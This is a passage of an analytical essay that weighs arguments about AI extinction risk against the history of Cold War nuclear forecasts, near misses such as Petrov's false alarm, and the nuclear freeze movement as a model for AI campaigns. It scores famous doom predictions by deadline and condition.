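In a similar exchange about catastrophe, a sceptic might point out that people have often forecast doom and that civilisation is still here. A worried opponent replies that less capable species often die out when a more capable one arrives, as many large animals did after humans reached their continents. The sceptic objects that AI is a product, not a species. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree. They consider AI a normal technology, like electricity, and complain that utopian and dystopian visions both treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The opponent answers that AI, unlike electricity, can make plans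 of its own.

By this point the two are arguing about whether AI systems will pursue goals that people cannot control. Neither reference class can settle that, because each side assumed an answer when it chose its class. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, illustrates this. It accepts that if AI is unlike any earlier technology, society's stability through two centuries of great inventions is "much less reassuring", but it argues that AI is not so different. If that is right, the historical record is reassuring, but the claim about AI has to be established first.

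This does not make all reference classes equally bad. In *Multitudinous outside views*, David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong tournament record, considers how to predict how long Kim Jong Un, then 37, will live. Life expectancy for North Korean men is 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The best match might be the class of dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi of Libya gave up a nuclear programme and was later killed, but Kim is its only member. Manheim concludes that the choice of class depends on a person's model of how the world works.

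A reference class is better when its members share whatever causes the outcome. Life expectancy tables predict deaths from heart disease much better than they predict coups. For AI, the fate of earlier inventions is more relevant if the main danger is people misusing a tool, while the fate of displaced species is more relevant if it is a system acting against people. Choosing between these classes can be reasonable, but the choice rests partly on the inside view.

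Manheim recommends consulting several reference classes at once. The spread of their estimates is informative. Freitas-Groff's classes, for example, gave extinction risks from far below 1% to several percent, so anyone very confident of either safety or doom needs an argument beyond base rates. However, a commenter on Manheim's post points out that the number of possible classes is unlimited, and that the ones a forecaster thinks of first reflect that forecaster's past experience. An average of many classes can therefore still be biased by the forecaster's choice of classes.

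Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes rather than choose a reference class, and to draw only weak, vague predictions. But causal reasoning about a technology that does not yet exist is hard to check, and a detailed plan misled Kahneman's textbook team. Someone who refuses every comparison has little to go on except how plausible each step feels. Yudkowsky's forecast of human extinction is also far stronger than the modest predictions this method was supposed to produce.

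### A long list of failed warnings

Alexander mainly criticizes arguments that rely on a single example, but Mueller gives many. Besides Wells, Toynbee and Morgenthau, Mueller quotes the American ambassador Joseph Grew, who thought a future war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world".

Many examples can be much better evidence than one. If nine in ten alarms are false, then ten alarms picked at random will all be false about 35% of the time. If only half are false, this will happen about 0.1% of the time. Ten false alarms out of ten would therefore be strong evidence that most alarms are false, provided that the ten were picked at random.

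Someone who looks only for failed warnings can compile a long list of them, however often warnings actually fail. The list is evidence of the failure rate only if correct warnings could also have been included. A fair list of twentieth-century warnings about war would include the warnings in the 1930s that Germany was about to start one.

The examples also overlap. Grew, Toynbee and Morgenthau all expected another great war, and all three were wrong because the same war never came. The list is evidence that several eminent people were overconfident, but it has far more names than separate tests of whether feared dangers are real.

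The record also depends on which forecasts are counted. *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post, calls the argument from failed prophets valid but weak. In a passage he contributed, Will Petillo notes that most doomsday claims have been religious, and counts only the claims that many relevant experts supported. He judges that overpopulation was a false alarm, the ozone hole and nuclear war were real dangers that cooperation averted, and climate change is probably real. Petillo wrote the list from memory, and four cases are too few for a base rate. His judgment about nuclear war also assumes that Mueller is wrong. But he is right to separate expert warnings from religious prophecy, since the warnings about AI have substantial expert support.

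Alexander's objection applies even to a long list if its compiler went looking for failures, but it would not apply to a complete count of expert warnings that followed a rule fixed in advance. It also does not address Mueller's separate reasons for thinking a major war was unlikely, which depend on the history of the Cold War and not on the number of failed forecasts.

Even a hand-picked list of failed forecasts is useful against claims of certainty. If experts were right nearly every time they called a disaster certain, it would be hard to find many failures. Grew and Morgenthau both presented war as practically inevitable, so their mistakes are a good reason to distrust anyone who says AI will certainly kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to distrust someone who puts the chance at 10%.

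## The case that the Cold War was a lucky or hard-won escape

A danger can be real even if people escape it, so, contrary to Mueller, the absence of a nuclear war does not show that the forecasts were mistaken. A passenger who screams when the driver runs a red light is right about the risk, whether the car misses everyone by luck or because the scream made the driver brake.

People who discuss the Cold War often confuse two claims. One is that the danger of nuclear war was high and the world was lucky. The other is that warnings led people to reduce the danger. If the world was lucky, the absence of nuclear war is poor evidence that governments can handle a dangerous technology, and it would be foolish to take a similar gamble with AI. If the warnings worked, alarm is useful, and people who relax because past predictions of disaster didn't come true may be giving up what kept them safe.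 The two claims also partly compete, because the more the warnings reduced the danger, the less luck the world needed.

If true, each claim removes a reason to doubt the people who think AI is dangerous, though neither is direct evidence that they are right.

### Three near misses

The argument from luck relies mainly on near misses, which are incidents that could have led to nuclear war and did not.

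On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force B-59, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo, to surface. According to the science magazine Nautilus, two of the three senior officers thought they were under full attack and wanted to fire the torpedo at a nearby aircraft carrier. The third, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed the idea, and the submarine surfaced safely. Vadim Orlov, another officer aboard, recalled instead that the captain lost his temper and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, but calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer.

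On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon's command centre and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet missile strike on its way. Bomber crews prepared for take-off and some fighters left the ground. Duty officers then checked the warning satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and within minutes judged the alarm to be false. Data from a training simulation of an attack had got into the live warning system.

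Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. US-Soviet relations were very bad, because earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed none. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm. Petrov later said that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, might have reported an attack.

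### How close they came

In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), the London research institute Chatham House examined such cases and concluded that the world "has, indeed, been lucky". It found that individuals had prevented disaster on several occasions through their own decisions, often against protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Tertrais judged that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war and some were very distant from it, and that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were, with rare exceptions, prudent and careful.

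Part of this dispute is about what to call luck. The philosopher Dupuy, in *The War That Must Not Occur*, points out that in a near miss, chance can either cause the dangerous incident or prevent the disaster. In 1979, training data reached the wrong screens by bad luck, but officers then compared the warning with other sensors, as their job required. That incident looks more like a safety system working than like a lucky escape.

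Whether the Petrov case shows luck or a reliable safeguard depends on what other officers would have done. If nearly all would have doubted a five-missile attack, human judgment was a reliable safeguard and Tertrais is right about this case. If only one in five would have, the world was lucky that Petrov was on duty. Petrov's remark about his colleagues suggests it was luck, but that is one man's guess. Petrov also could not launch missiles himself. For the false alarm to cause a nuclear war, his superiors would have had to believe it without radar confirmation, and Soviet leaders would have had to order a retaliation.

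B-59 is the most worrying of the three because the weapon was on board and the officers were out of touch with Moscow, which left very few steps before a launch. Even so, the two accounts differ on how near they came to firing, and nobody can know whether Kennedy would have answered the loss of an aircraft carrier with nuclear weapons.

The historian Gavin (2020) suggests in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. If so, the argument from luck depends largely on two weeks in 1962, and the forecasters of the 1970s and 1980s feared a danger that had mostly passed. Benoît Pelopidas, who worked on the Chatham House report, worries about the opposite error. His article *The unbearable lightness of luck* argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. A government that believes it can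 manage any crisis has less reason to avoid one.

### What the odds rest on

Kennedy's reported estimate is the most famous figure in this debate, but writers disagree about what he was estimating. The astronomer Martin Rees (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2012) reports it as odds of "somewhere between one-in-three and even" for nuclear war. Stigler's *The Danger of False Peril* (2016) reports it as the chance of war with the Soviet Union, which is closer to Nye's reading. The figure comes from a memoir by Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen, who recalled the president mentioning it after the crisis. It was an impression Kennedy formed under great strain, without any calculation.

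Other members of the government also thought they had been lucky, but not all of them thought the odds had been so bad. Former secretary of state Dean Acheson credited "plain dumb luck", and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later said that Kennedy and Khrushchev had been "lucky as well as wise". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in the 1980s that the risk of escalation to nuclear weapons might have been as large as one in a hundred. Kennedy and Bundy were both well informed and sat through the same meetings, but they probably judged the danger very differently. Their figures could both be right if Kennedy meant any war and Bundy meant a nuclear one, but then only about one superpower war in thirty, or one in fifty, would have gone nuclear, which is hard to believe of two countries with thousands of warheads.

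Stigler finds it sobering that a leader would start such a confrontation while believing the risk was so high. Kennedy's willingness to start it could also be a reason to doubt that he meant the figure as a considered probability.

Probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers use for nuclear reactors and space systems, is one way to improve on impressions. Engineers break an accident into a chain of failures, estimate how likely each one is, and multiply the probabilities. Hellman, who has applied the method to nuclear deterrence, explains that it is harder to use there because crises come in every degree of severity, whereas a reactor's cooling pump either works or has failed.

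Suppose a crisis as grave as the Cuban Missile Crisis happens once every fifty years. If one in ten such crises leads to the use of nuclear weapons, the risk is one in 500 per year. If half do, it is one in 100. History offers some evidence about how often grave crises happen, but none has led to the use of nuclear weapons, so the chance that one would is a matter of judgment. Splitting the risk this way shows which guess matters most.

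Rees compares the Cold War to Russian roulette with one or two bullets in the gun. The player will probably survive but is still reckless to play. Rees would not have accepted even a one-in-six chance of hundreds of millions of deaths to prevent a certain Soviet invasion of western Europe. The comparison shows why survival doesn't prove that the risk was small. It does less to defend Morgenthau and Snow. Even at Kennedy's worst estimate, war was no more likely than not, so people who called it certain were badly overconfident.

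Dupuy makes the opposite mistake about luck when he writes that it is reasonable to expect luck to "grow tired" of the coin always coming up heads, and that tails should have come up long ago. A run of heads does not make tails more likely. Nye rejects the coin comparison and likens human affairs to loaded dice, where one throw, such as the crisis of 1962, can change the odds on the next. If Nye is right, the risk can fall over time because people learn from danger, which takes effort as well as luck.

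### Whether the warnings helped

Warnings can have averted a war only if they changed what governments did and those changes made war less likely. The 1963 test ban is a fairly good example of warnings changing what governments did, but a poor example of such a change making war less likely.

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Out of the nuclear shadow* (Mian, 2015) recounts that the fallout travelled a hundred miles and fell on hundreds of Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists then led a long campaign against such tests. On 28 April 1962 the chemist Linus Pauling joined a protest outside the White House. He protested again the next day, then went inside for a dinner to which Kennedy had invited him and other Nobel laureates. About eighteen months later Kennedy signed the Partial Test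 Ban Treaty, and Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize for helping to bring it about.

But the Cuban crisis came between that dinner and the treaty, so fear of war may have done as much as the protests to bring the treaty about. The treaty also allowed both countries to keep testing underground, and they did. It protected people from fallout, the protesters' most immediate complaint, but did not stop the arms race.

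The nuclear freeze movement tried to stop the arms race. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, traces it to 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That year activists put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote, in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Similar measures went before about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. The Reagan administration helped the movement grow. One of its defence officials said the country could recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and everyone would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around". On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York.

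Reagan's language changed as the protest movement grew. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war could not be won, as he and Gorbachev would jointly declare in 1985, and he told the protesters that he was with them. The timing is good evidence that the protests affected what Reagan said, but weaker evidence that they affected policy. According to The Nation (2023), Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, and weeks later the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov called the American arms build-up insane. New American missiles arrived in West Germany on schedule that November.

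Mian credits the movement and its European and Soviet allies with bringing about the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where he says Reagan and Gorbachev in effect agreed to end the arms race. But the summit ended without an agreement. In December 1987 the two governments signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, and his arrival is the most obvious difference between the hostility of 1983 and the diplomacy that followed.

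Some scholars attribute the change in policy to Reagan himself. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) traces his wish to eliminate nuclear weapons to long before the freeze movement. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer dates the change to January 1984, before Gorbachev took power but after the protests had peaked, and attributes it largely to Reagan's own growing fear of nuclear war. On her account, warnings of another kind could still have influenced him. In October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed.

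On this evidence, the movement probably made it easier for Reagan to negotiate and may have made him want to do so sooner. Nobody has shown that it prevented a nuclear war, which is a much stronger claim.

Mian's history also includes many warnings that failed. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt that the bomb might become a permanent menace. In 1945 scientists in Chicago urged an international agreement to prevent an arms race, and in 1949 a government committee advised against building the hydrogen bomb. Officials disregarded all three. An earlier warning helped to start the race. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in England, told the British government that Germany might be developing an atomic bomb and that the best reply was to have one too. Their memorandum led to Britain's nuclear weapons programme. People who credit warnings with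 saving the world should also count warnings that officials ignored or that made matters worse.

### The prophet who is heeded

Dupuy's work on catastrophe addresses a problem for anyone who gives a warning. If people listen and prevent the disaster, the prophet looks mistaken. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that God will destroy their city in forty days. They repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious because his prophecy has not come true. A count of failed prophecies would include Jonah's, even though his warning saved the city.

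Dupuy's answer is to treat the catastrophe as bound to happen while working to postpone it, forever if possible. He thinks people who see a disaster as merely possible will see its absence as equally possible, and will not try hard enough to prevent it. This may be a good way to motivate people, but it makes the forecasts less informative. Listeners who know that a speaker will call any sufficiently terrible event certain learn little from that claim about how likely the event is. If some AI researchers exaggerate their fears to make people act, listeners have good reason to discount what they say.

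The point about Jonah also applies only where people did what the prophet asked. Snow had made an exception only for drastic disarmament. The nuclear powers spent the 1960s building more weapons, and the decade still passed without a nuclear war, so his forecast was wrong, and not because people heeded it.

### The freeze as a model for AI

People who want to stop the development of more capable AI cite this history. Lovely's article presents the nuclear freeze as a model because Forsberg's demand was simple and bound both sides, and because it attracted Catholic bishops, labour unions and retired admirals as well as pacifists. The campaign group Irreplaceable organised a national walkout on 20 October 2026, with partners including the Women's March and National Nurses United. Its web page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, says that experts called the nuclear freeze naive, that a million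 people filled Central Park, and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports that activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of the protest.

This version of events leaves out several years. Nine months after the march, Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech, and the two governments never adopted the freeze the marchers wanted. Campaigners could still learn from this that a movement can fail to win its demand and yet help to produce a treaty that goes further. The 1987 agreement abolished a class of missiles, whereas a freeze would have kept them at their existing numbers.

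Critics of the freeze draw a different conclusion from the same treaty. At the end of November 2026, a group opposed to AI launched another campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, calls those who want to freeze AI its "most dogmatic opponents", and recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer described the original freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". The Soviet Union had been deploying new missiles that could reach all of western Europe since 1976, and the American missiles meant to counter them did not arrive until late 1983. Conservatives in the 1980s objected that a freeze in 1982 would have kept the Soviet missiles and stopped the American ones, giving Moscow less reason to give up its own. This is plausible, though Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and might have given them up anyway.

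The campaigns also differ in a way that neither side emphasizes. Forsberg's freeze called for an agreement between rivals, while Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a path to American federal legislation, with binding rules by the start of 2030. A national law could reduce the risk from companies in the United States, but it would not by itself restrain anyone else, so the freeze is a weaker precedent for it than the campaign suggests.

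An opinion piece in Common Dreams also argues from luck, warning that people have "thus far narrowly survived the nuclear age" and may not survive AI if they ignore the lessons of that age. This gives people who already believe AI is dangerous a reason not to race towards it, but the near misses of the Cold War don't show doubters whether AI could kill everyone.

### Arms control in late 2026

Many of the achievements credited to the warnings have not lasted. The United States and Russia both abandoned the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, each accusing the other of cheating. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 2023. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The 1963 test ban is still in force, and so is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members by Nye's count.

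*AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July and urged governments to halt the nuclear and AI arms races. They also warned that using AI in nuclear systems was eroding human control over decisions about those systems.

The nuclear record is therefore still open, though a future war would not make every forecast correct. A nuclear war in 2030 would show that the weapons had remained dangerous, but Snow would still have been wrong about the 1960s.

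### Whether the argument can lose

A sceptic may object that this position cannot be proved wrong. If peace continues, its defenders can credit luck or their own warnings, and if war comes, they can say they were right. The objection is fair against someone who switches between luck and warnings whenever one explanation is challenged, but less fair against someone who chooses one and says what would count against it.

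Peace is some evidence against the luck claim, because it was more likely if the danger was small. Archives could provide more evidence. The Petrov incident would look much less close if Soviet records showed that a warning like his had to pass several more independent checks before anyone could launch, and closer if they showed that commanders had orders to launch on a satellite warning alone. A system so badly run that only luck prevented a general war should probably also have produced some lesser disaster, such as an accidental nuclear explosion or a single unauthorised launch. Bombers have crashed with nuclear weapons on board, but none of those weapons has produced a nuclear explosion. This is some evidence that the safeguards were better than the luck claim implies, although it concerns the design of bombs more than the judgment of leaders in a crisis.

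The claim about warnings is easier to test, because it concerns what particular people decided and why. It would be weaker if private papers showed that Kennedy and Reagan had settled on their policies before the protests or paid little attention to them. Comparing countries also helps test it. The Soviet government did not tolerate an independent mass movement against its own weapons, yet it too avoided nuclear war, and it gave up more missiles than the United States did under the 1987 treaty. So public protest at home was not necessary for restraint. However, Mian counts Soviet scientists among the movement's allies, and records of what they told Gorbachev and whether he listened could strengthen or weaken the claim.

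## Which nuclear forecasts are counted and which of them failed

To show that a forecaster was wrong, we have to know what they predicted and by when. The famous nuclear warnings differ a great deal on both points. Only some had a deadline. Many were conditional, describing what will happen if, or unless, people do something else. Some predicted a war, and others predicted what a war would do to humanity.

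### Snow's certainty

C. P. Snow's 1960 forecast is the easiest to score. He said thermonuclear war was certain within the decade unless the nuclear powers disarmed drastically, and Schelling recalls that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. Snow made no prediction for the case in which they did disarm, so drastic cuts would have made the forecast untestable. Instead, the world's stockpile grew from about 20,000 nuclear warheads in 1960 to nearly 40,000 in 1970, and the forecast failed because there was no nuclear war.

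Snow made the forecast in a December 1960 speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, though his own wording was a little different. He described a choice between restricting nuclear arms, starting with a token agreement to stop tests, and an arms race in which China and several other states would have bombs within six years. If the race went on, he said, some of those bombs would go off within ten years.

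The arms race continued after the 1963 test ban, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so the world of 1970 was much closer to the one Snow feared than to the one he recommended. This weakens the argument that the treaty was the token agreement he wanted and that his warning therefore no longer applied. His forecast also did not require a thermonuclear war. By his own wording, a single bomb exploding by accident would have fulfilled it, and that did not happen.

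Snow's certainty makes his failure worse. The Brier score for a single forecast is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. His 100% forecast scores 1, the worst possible. A 30% forecast would have scored 0.09, or 0.49 if the war had come.

Snow reasoned that if enough states built enough weapons, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. This may be true, but it doesn't imply that any would go off within ten years. A constant yearly risk would have to be about 37% to reach 99% over ten years, and Snow gave no reason to think it was anywhere near that high.

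Snow later made a similar forecast about food. Time (1968) reported his warning that the world might enter large-scale famine in perhaps ten years, with a major catastrophe before 2000. He thought this could be avoided only if rich countries gave perhaps 20% of their national product in aid for fifteen years, while poor countries grew food more efficiently and slowed their population growth. The aid never approached that level, but harvests rose and birth rates fell, so the conditions were partly met. There were terrible famines, but not the "sea of famine" that he expected to surround the rich countries. The head of the UN's food agency had disagreed with him at the time because new strains of rice and other cereals were already raising yields.

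### Russell, Szilard and Morgenthau

The philosopher Bertrand Russell campaigned against nuclear weapons for the last twenty-five years of his life and made several forecasts, with mixed results. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that there would probably be no great war within ten years. *Has Man a Future?* (Russell, 1961) includes the full speech. This forecast roughly held, since the Korean War killed millions but did not become a general war between the great powers. He also expected bombs to become cheaper and much more destructive, scientists to find a way to fuse hydrogen, and the Soviet Union to have its own bomb within a few years. He was right about all of this except perhaps the cost.

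Russell made a bolder forecast in 1950. He wrote that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, one of three things would come about before the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly of major weapons. None of them happened. UnHerd later suggested several candidates for the unforeseeable event, including the fall of communism and mutually assured destruction. But strategists were already writing about deterrence in 1946, so mutually assured destruction, at least, was foreseeable. Because Russell's exception could be used to excuse any miss, it is fairer to count the forecast as a failure.

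Russell argued in 1961 that nuclear war could start by accident. American bombers had set off towards the Soviet Union after radar operators mistook flights of birds, and once the moon, for an attack. Russell thought a fatal mistake was improbable in any one month but would become "almost a certainty" over the years if both sides kept a policy of instant retaliation. His argument resembles Snow's but is much easier to defend because it sets no deadline. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of an accidental war would reach 99%, but only after about 460 years, so 65 years without one do not refute his argument.

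Russell made a riskier forecast about Berlin, where the two sides were in a dangerous dispute as he wrote. He thought they might draw back from the brink, but that pride was at least as likely to drive them on until both perished. They drew back, but a miss at roughly even odds is weak evidence of bad judgment. Russell also did not treat the peaceful end of the next crisis, over Cuba, as a reason to worry less. In *The Last Essay* he wrote that Khrushchev's nerve had failed at the last moment, and that this had let the world live until the next crisis.

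Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the cobalt bomb, gave a speech at nine American colleges and universities that was published as *Are We on the Road to War?* (Szilard, 1962). He said that the chances of getting through the next ten years without war were slim, and that war seemed inevitable to him unless America and Russia changed how they behaved towards each other. He asked his listeners whether they would give 2% of their incomes to political campaigns that might bring about that change.

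The ten years passed without such a war. The forecast therefore failed unless the two governments changed their behaviour enough to meet Szilard's condition. Relations improved after the Cuban crisis, with a hotline and a partial test ban, but the arms race continued. Szilard had blamed the arms race for much of the danger, so these changes probably did not meet his condition. He correctly expected an uneasy compromise over Berlin.

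Hans Morgenthau's forecast, which Mueller quotes, comes from a private conversation. The law professor Francis Boyle visited Morgenthau, who had a serious heart problem, in Manhattan on 10 November 1979, about eight months before Morgenthau died. In his essay *2011*, about humanity's prospects, Boyle recalls asking him at the end of a short meeting what he thought about the future of international relations. Morgenthau replied that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war.

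He gave no date. According to Boyle, he did not expect to live to see the war but feared that Boyle might, and he thought the international system was too unstable to survive for long. On one reading he was right about the system, since the superpower rivalry ended about twelve years later, but it ended without the war he had said nobody could prevent.

### Schell and the Doomsday Clock

The forecast in Jonathan Schell's best-seller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) is harder to score. Schell concludes that people will one day either end human life or rid the Earth of nuclear weapons, and adds that "it is hard to believe that it will not be soon". More than forty years later, neither has happened. The world has about a quarter as many warheads as in 1982, but Schell thought survival required complete disarmament, both nuclear and conventional.

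Schell was therefore wrong that the choice would come soon, in any ordinary sense of "soon". He may also have been wrong that there was no lasting middle course, though a defender can answer that the choice is still ahead. In the same sentence, he wrote that he believed people would wake up to the danger and choose to survive, so it is a mistake to list him with those who forecast certain doom.

The Doomsday Clock is even harder to score, because it has no date for midnight and no probability attached to a minute, so four minutes does not mean twice the risk of eight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced it in 1947, at seven minutes to midnight, to show how close its editors thought the world was to disaster. The clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis, when it stood at seven minutes. The editors moved it to four minutes in January 1981, and the psychologist Nicholas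 Humphrey named a televised lecture, *Four Minutes to Midnight*, after the new setting (Humphrey, 1981). It has stood at less than ninety seconds since January 2025, but the editors now also consider climate change and other dangers, so the recent settings are not comparable with those of the Cold War.

| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Condition | War or extinction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
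| Russell, 1950 | Extinction, barbarism or world government | 2000 | Nothing unforeseeable happens | Both | Failed |
| Snow, 1960, as reported by Schelling | Thermonuclear war is certain | 1970 | No drastic cuts in arsenals | War | Failed |
| Russell, 1961 | Accidental war becomes almost certain over time | None | Instant retaliation remains the policy | War | Still open |
| Szilard, 1962 | Slim chance of avoiding war for ten years | 1972 | The superpowers do not change their behaviour | War | Failed, unless better relations after 1962 count as the change |
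| Morgenthau, 1979 | Nothing can prevent a nuclear world war | None | None | War | No war so far |
| Doomsday Clock, 1981 | Four minutes to midnight | None | None | Not specified | Impossible to score |
| Schell, 1982 | People will choose extinction or disarmament | "Soon" | None | Extinction | Neither so far |

Three of the seven forecasts had a clear deadline, and all three failed or probably failed. The other four avoided clear failure mainly because they were vague about timing, which does not count in their favour.

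### War and extinction

"A nuclear war will happen" and "a nuclear war would end humanity" are separate claims. The probability that nuclear war ends humanity is the probability of the war multiplied by the probability of extinction if it happens. For example, a 40% chance of war and a 5% chance that the war would cause extinction give a 2% chance of extinction by nuclear war. The forecasts that failed were mostly about whether there would be a war. The claim about extinction is untested because no such war has occurred.

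Some of the people who warned most loudly about nuclear war were less sure that it would cause extinction. Russell wrote in 1961 that nobody knew how a nuclear war would turn out. He thought it might kill everyone, leave a few bands of plunderers, or, at best, lead to harsh governments that rationed every necessity. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 warned only that a war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly" end the human race. Schell complained that American and Soviet leaders spoke as if the ruin of the warring countries, the end of civilisation, the extinction of humanity and the death of all life on Earth were the same thing.

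Official estimates of deaths fell well short of extinction. Russell cites a 1958 Pentagon report which estimated that a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians and everyone in western Europe and Britain. Together, they made up roughly a quarter of the world's population. Drèze (2025) writes in *Strategic Thinking and the Nuclear Garden Path* that Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, remembered 600 million deaths as one of the figures in circulation.

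Those estimates did not include the effects of smoke on the climate, which scientists first studied seriously in the early 1980s. Nuclear winter would need only existing arsenals, unlike the cobalt bomb, which nobody built. A team led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found in 2018 that a smaller war between India and Pakistan would send much less soot into the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed. Scientists still disagree about how much would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how long it would stay there. Even by Xia's estimate, about three billion people would be left alive, though the study does not show that they could all survive what followed.

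Optimistic forecasts about surviving a nuclear war are also untested. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, argued in *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962) that shelters could save the great majority of Americans in an all-out attack. Neither the bombing of Hiroshima nor the absence of an all-out attack since then shows whether he was right.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Philip Tetlock helped to organise, participants estimated the risks of nuclear catastrophe and human extinction separately. The typical nuclear expert gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and about a 0.5% chance that they would cause extinction. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave about 4% and 0.07%. Both groups thought even a nuclear catastrophe would very probably leave survivors.

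The nuclear record includes failed forecasts that an event would happen, so it may be a reason to doubt people who say that AI systems will soon escape human control. But because it contains no failed forecast of how deadly an event would be once it had begun, it gives little reason to doubt that such an escape would kill everyone, a claim that needs its own evidence.

### Which forecasts people remember

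The forecasts in the table are a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous, and people quote striking warnings more often than careful ones, even when both come from the same person. Morgenthau, for example, gave a lecture on nuclear war in May 1978, eighteen months before his conversation with Boyle. As Boyle (1982) summarises it in *International Law as a Basis for Conducting American Foreign Policy*, Morgenthau thought that power politics would eventually lead to a suicidal world war unless states formed a world government, which they could approach gradually through international organisations. Instead of this conditional forecast, people quote the remark he later made to Boyle in private, when he was sick and no longer saw a way to avoid such a war.

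Misquotation can also turn a cautious, conditional warning into a definite prediction. In his 1981 lecture, Humphrey quoted President Carter's farewell address as saying that "it is now only a matter of time" before someone let loose the world's nuclear weapons. Carter had actually said that it "may only be a matter of time", as arsenals grew and more governments acquired the bomb.

Collections of foolish nuclear forecasts leave out the many warnings that were moderate from the start. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by 9,235 scientists, which Russell reprints. They warned that if more countries acquired nuclear weapons, the danger of a reckless leader starting a war would greatly increase. They gave no date and did not call war inevitable. A 1962 New Left Review article on accidental war argued that nobody could put a number on the risk,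 but predicted that it would grow with the arsenals. The article also cited expert opinion that China would probably test a bomb between late 1962 and early 1964. China did so in October 1964, a few months later than the experts had predicted.

The public was divided too. Humphrey reported British polls in which nearly half of adults expected a nuclear war in their lifetime. That is an extraordinary level of fear, but more than half did not expect one. Someone who reads only the famous warnings could easily think that nearly everybody expected a nuclear war.

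Some failed forecasts are also missing from the usual lists because they were undramatic. In 1955, Nobel laureates meeting on the German island of Mainau declared that it was self-deception to think countries could still settle minor conflicts with traditional weapons. Later wars proved them wrong. Schelling points out that the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor did Britain in the Falklands or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where it faced heavy losses and a humiliating defeat. These wars are a better test of expert judgment than the absence of a world war, because the laureates' forecast could have come true in any of them.

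Forecasts of peace, by contrast, are missing because people looking for failed prophets have no use for them. Russell's 1945 forecast is one, and Pauling made another when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in December 1963. In his lecture, *Science and Peace* (Pauling, 1963), he said that there would never again be a great world war. He has been right so far, but he also predicted an age in which law would replace force, which has not arrived. Anyone judging whether Cold War scientists exaggerated the danger would have to count Pauling on both sides.

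Whether the warnings came true also depends on which part of them one checks. In June 1945 seven scientists on the American bomb project sent the government the Franck Report, which warned that using the bomb without an international agreement would start an arms race. It said other nations might need three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union took four. *Scorpions in a Bottle* (1961), published in Caltech's *Engineering and Science*, observed that those who had taken a dark view in 1945 had turned out to be right. That was a reasonable verdict in 1961 on forecasts of an arms race, but a scorer who looks only for a nuclear war would overlook those forecasts.

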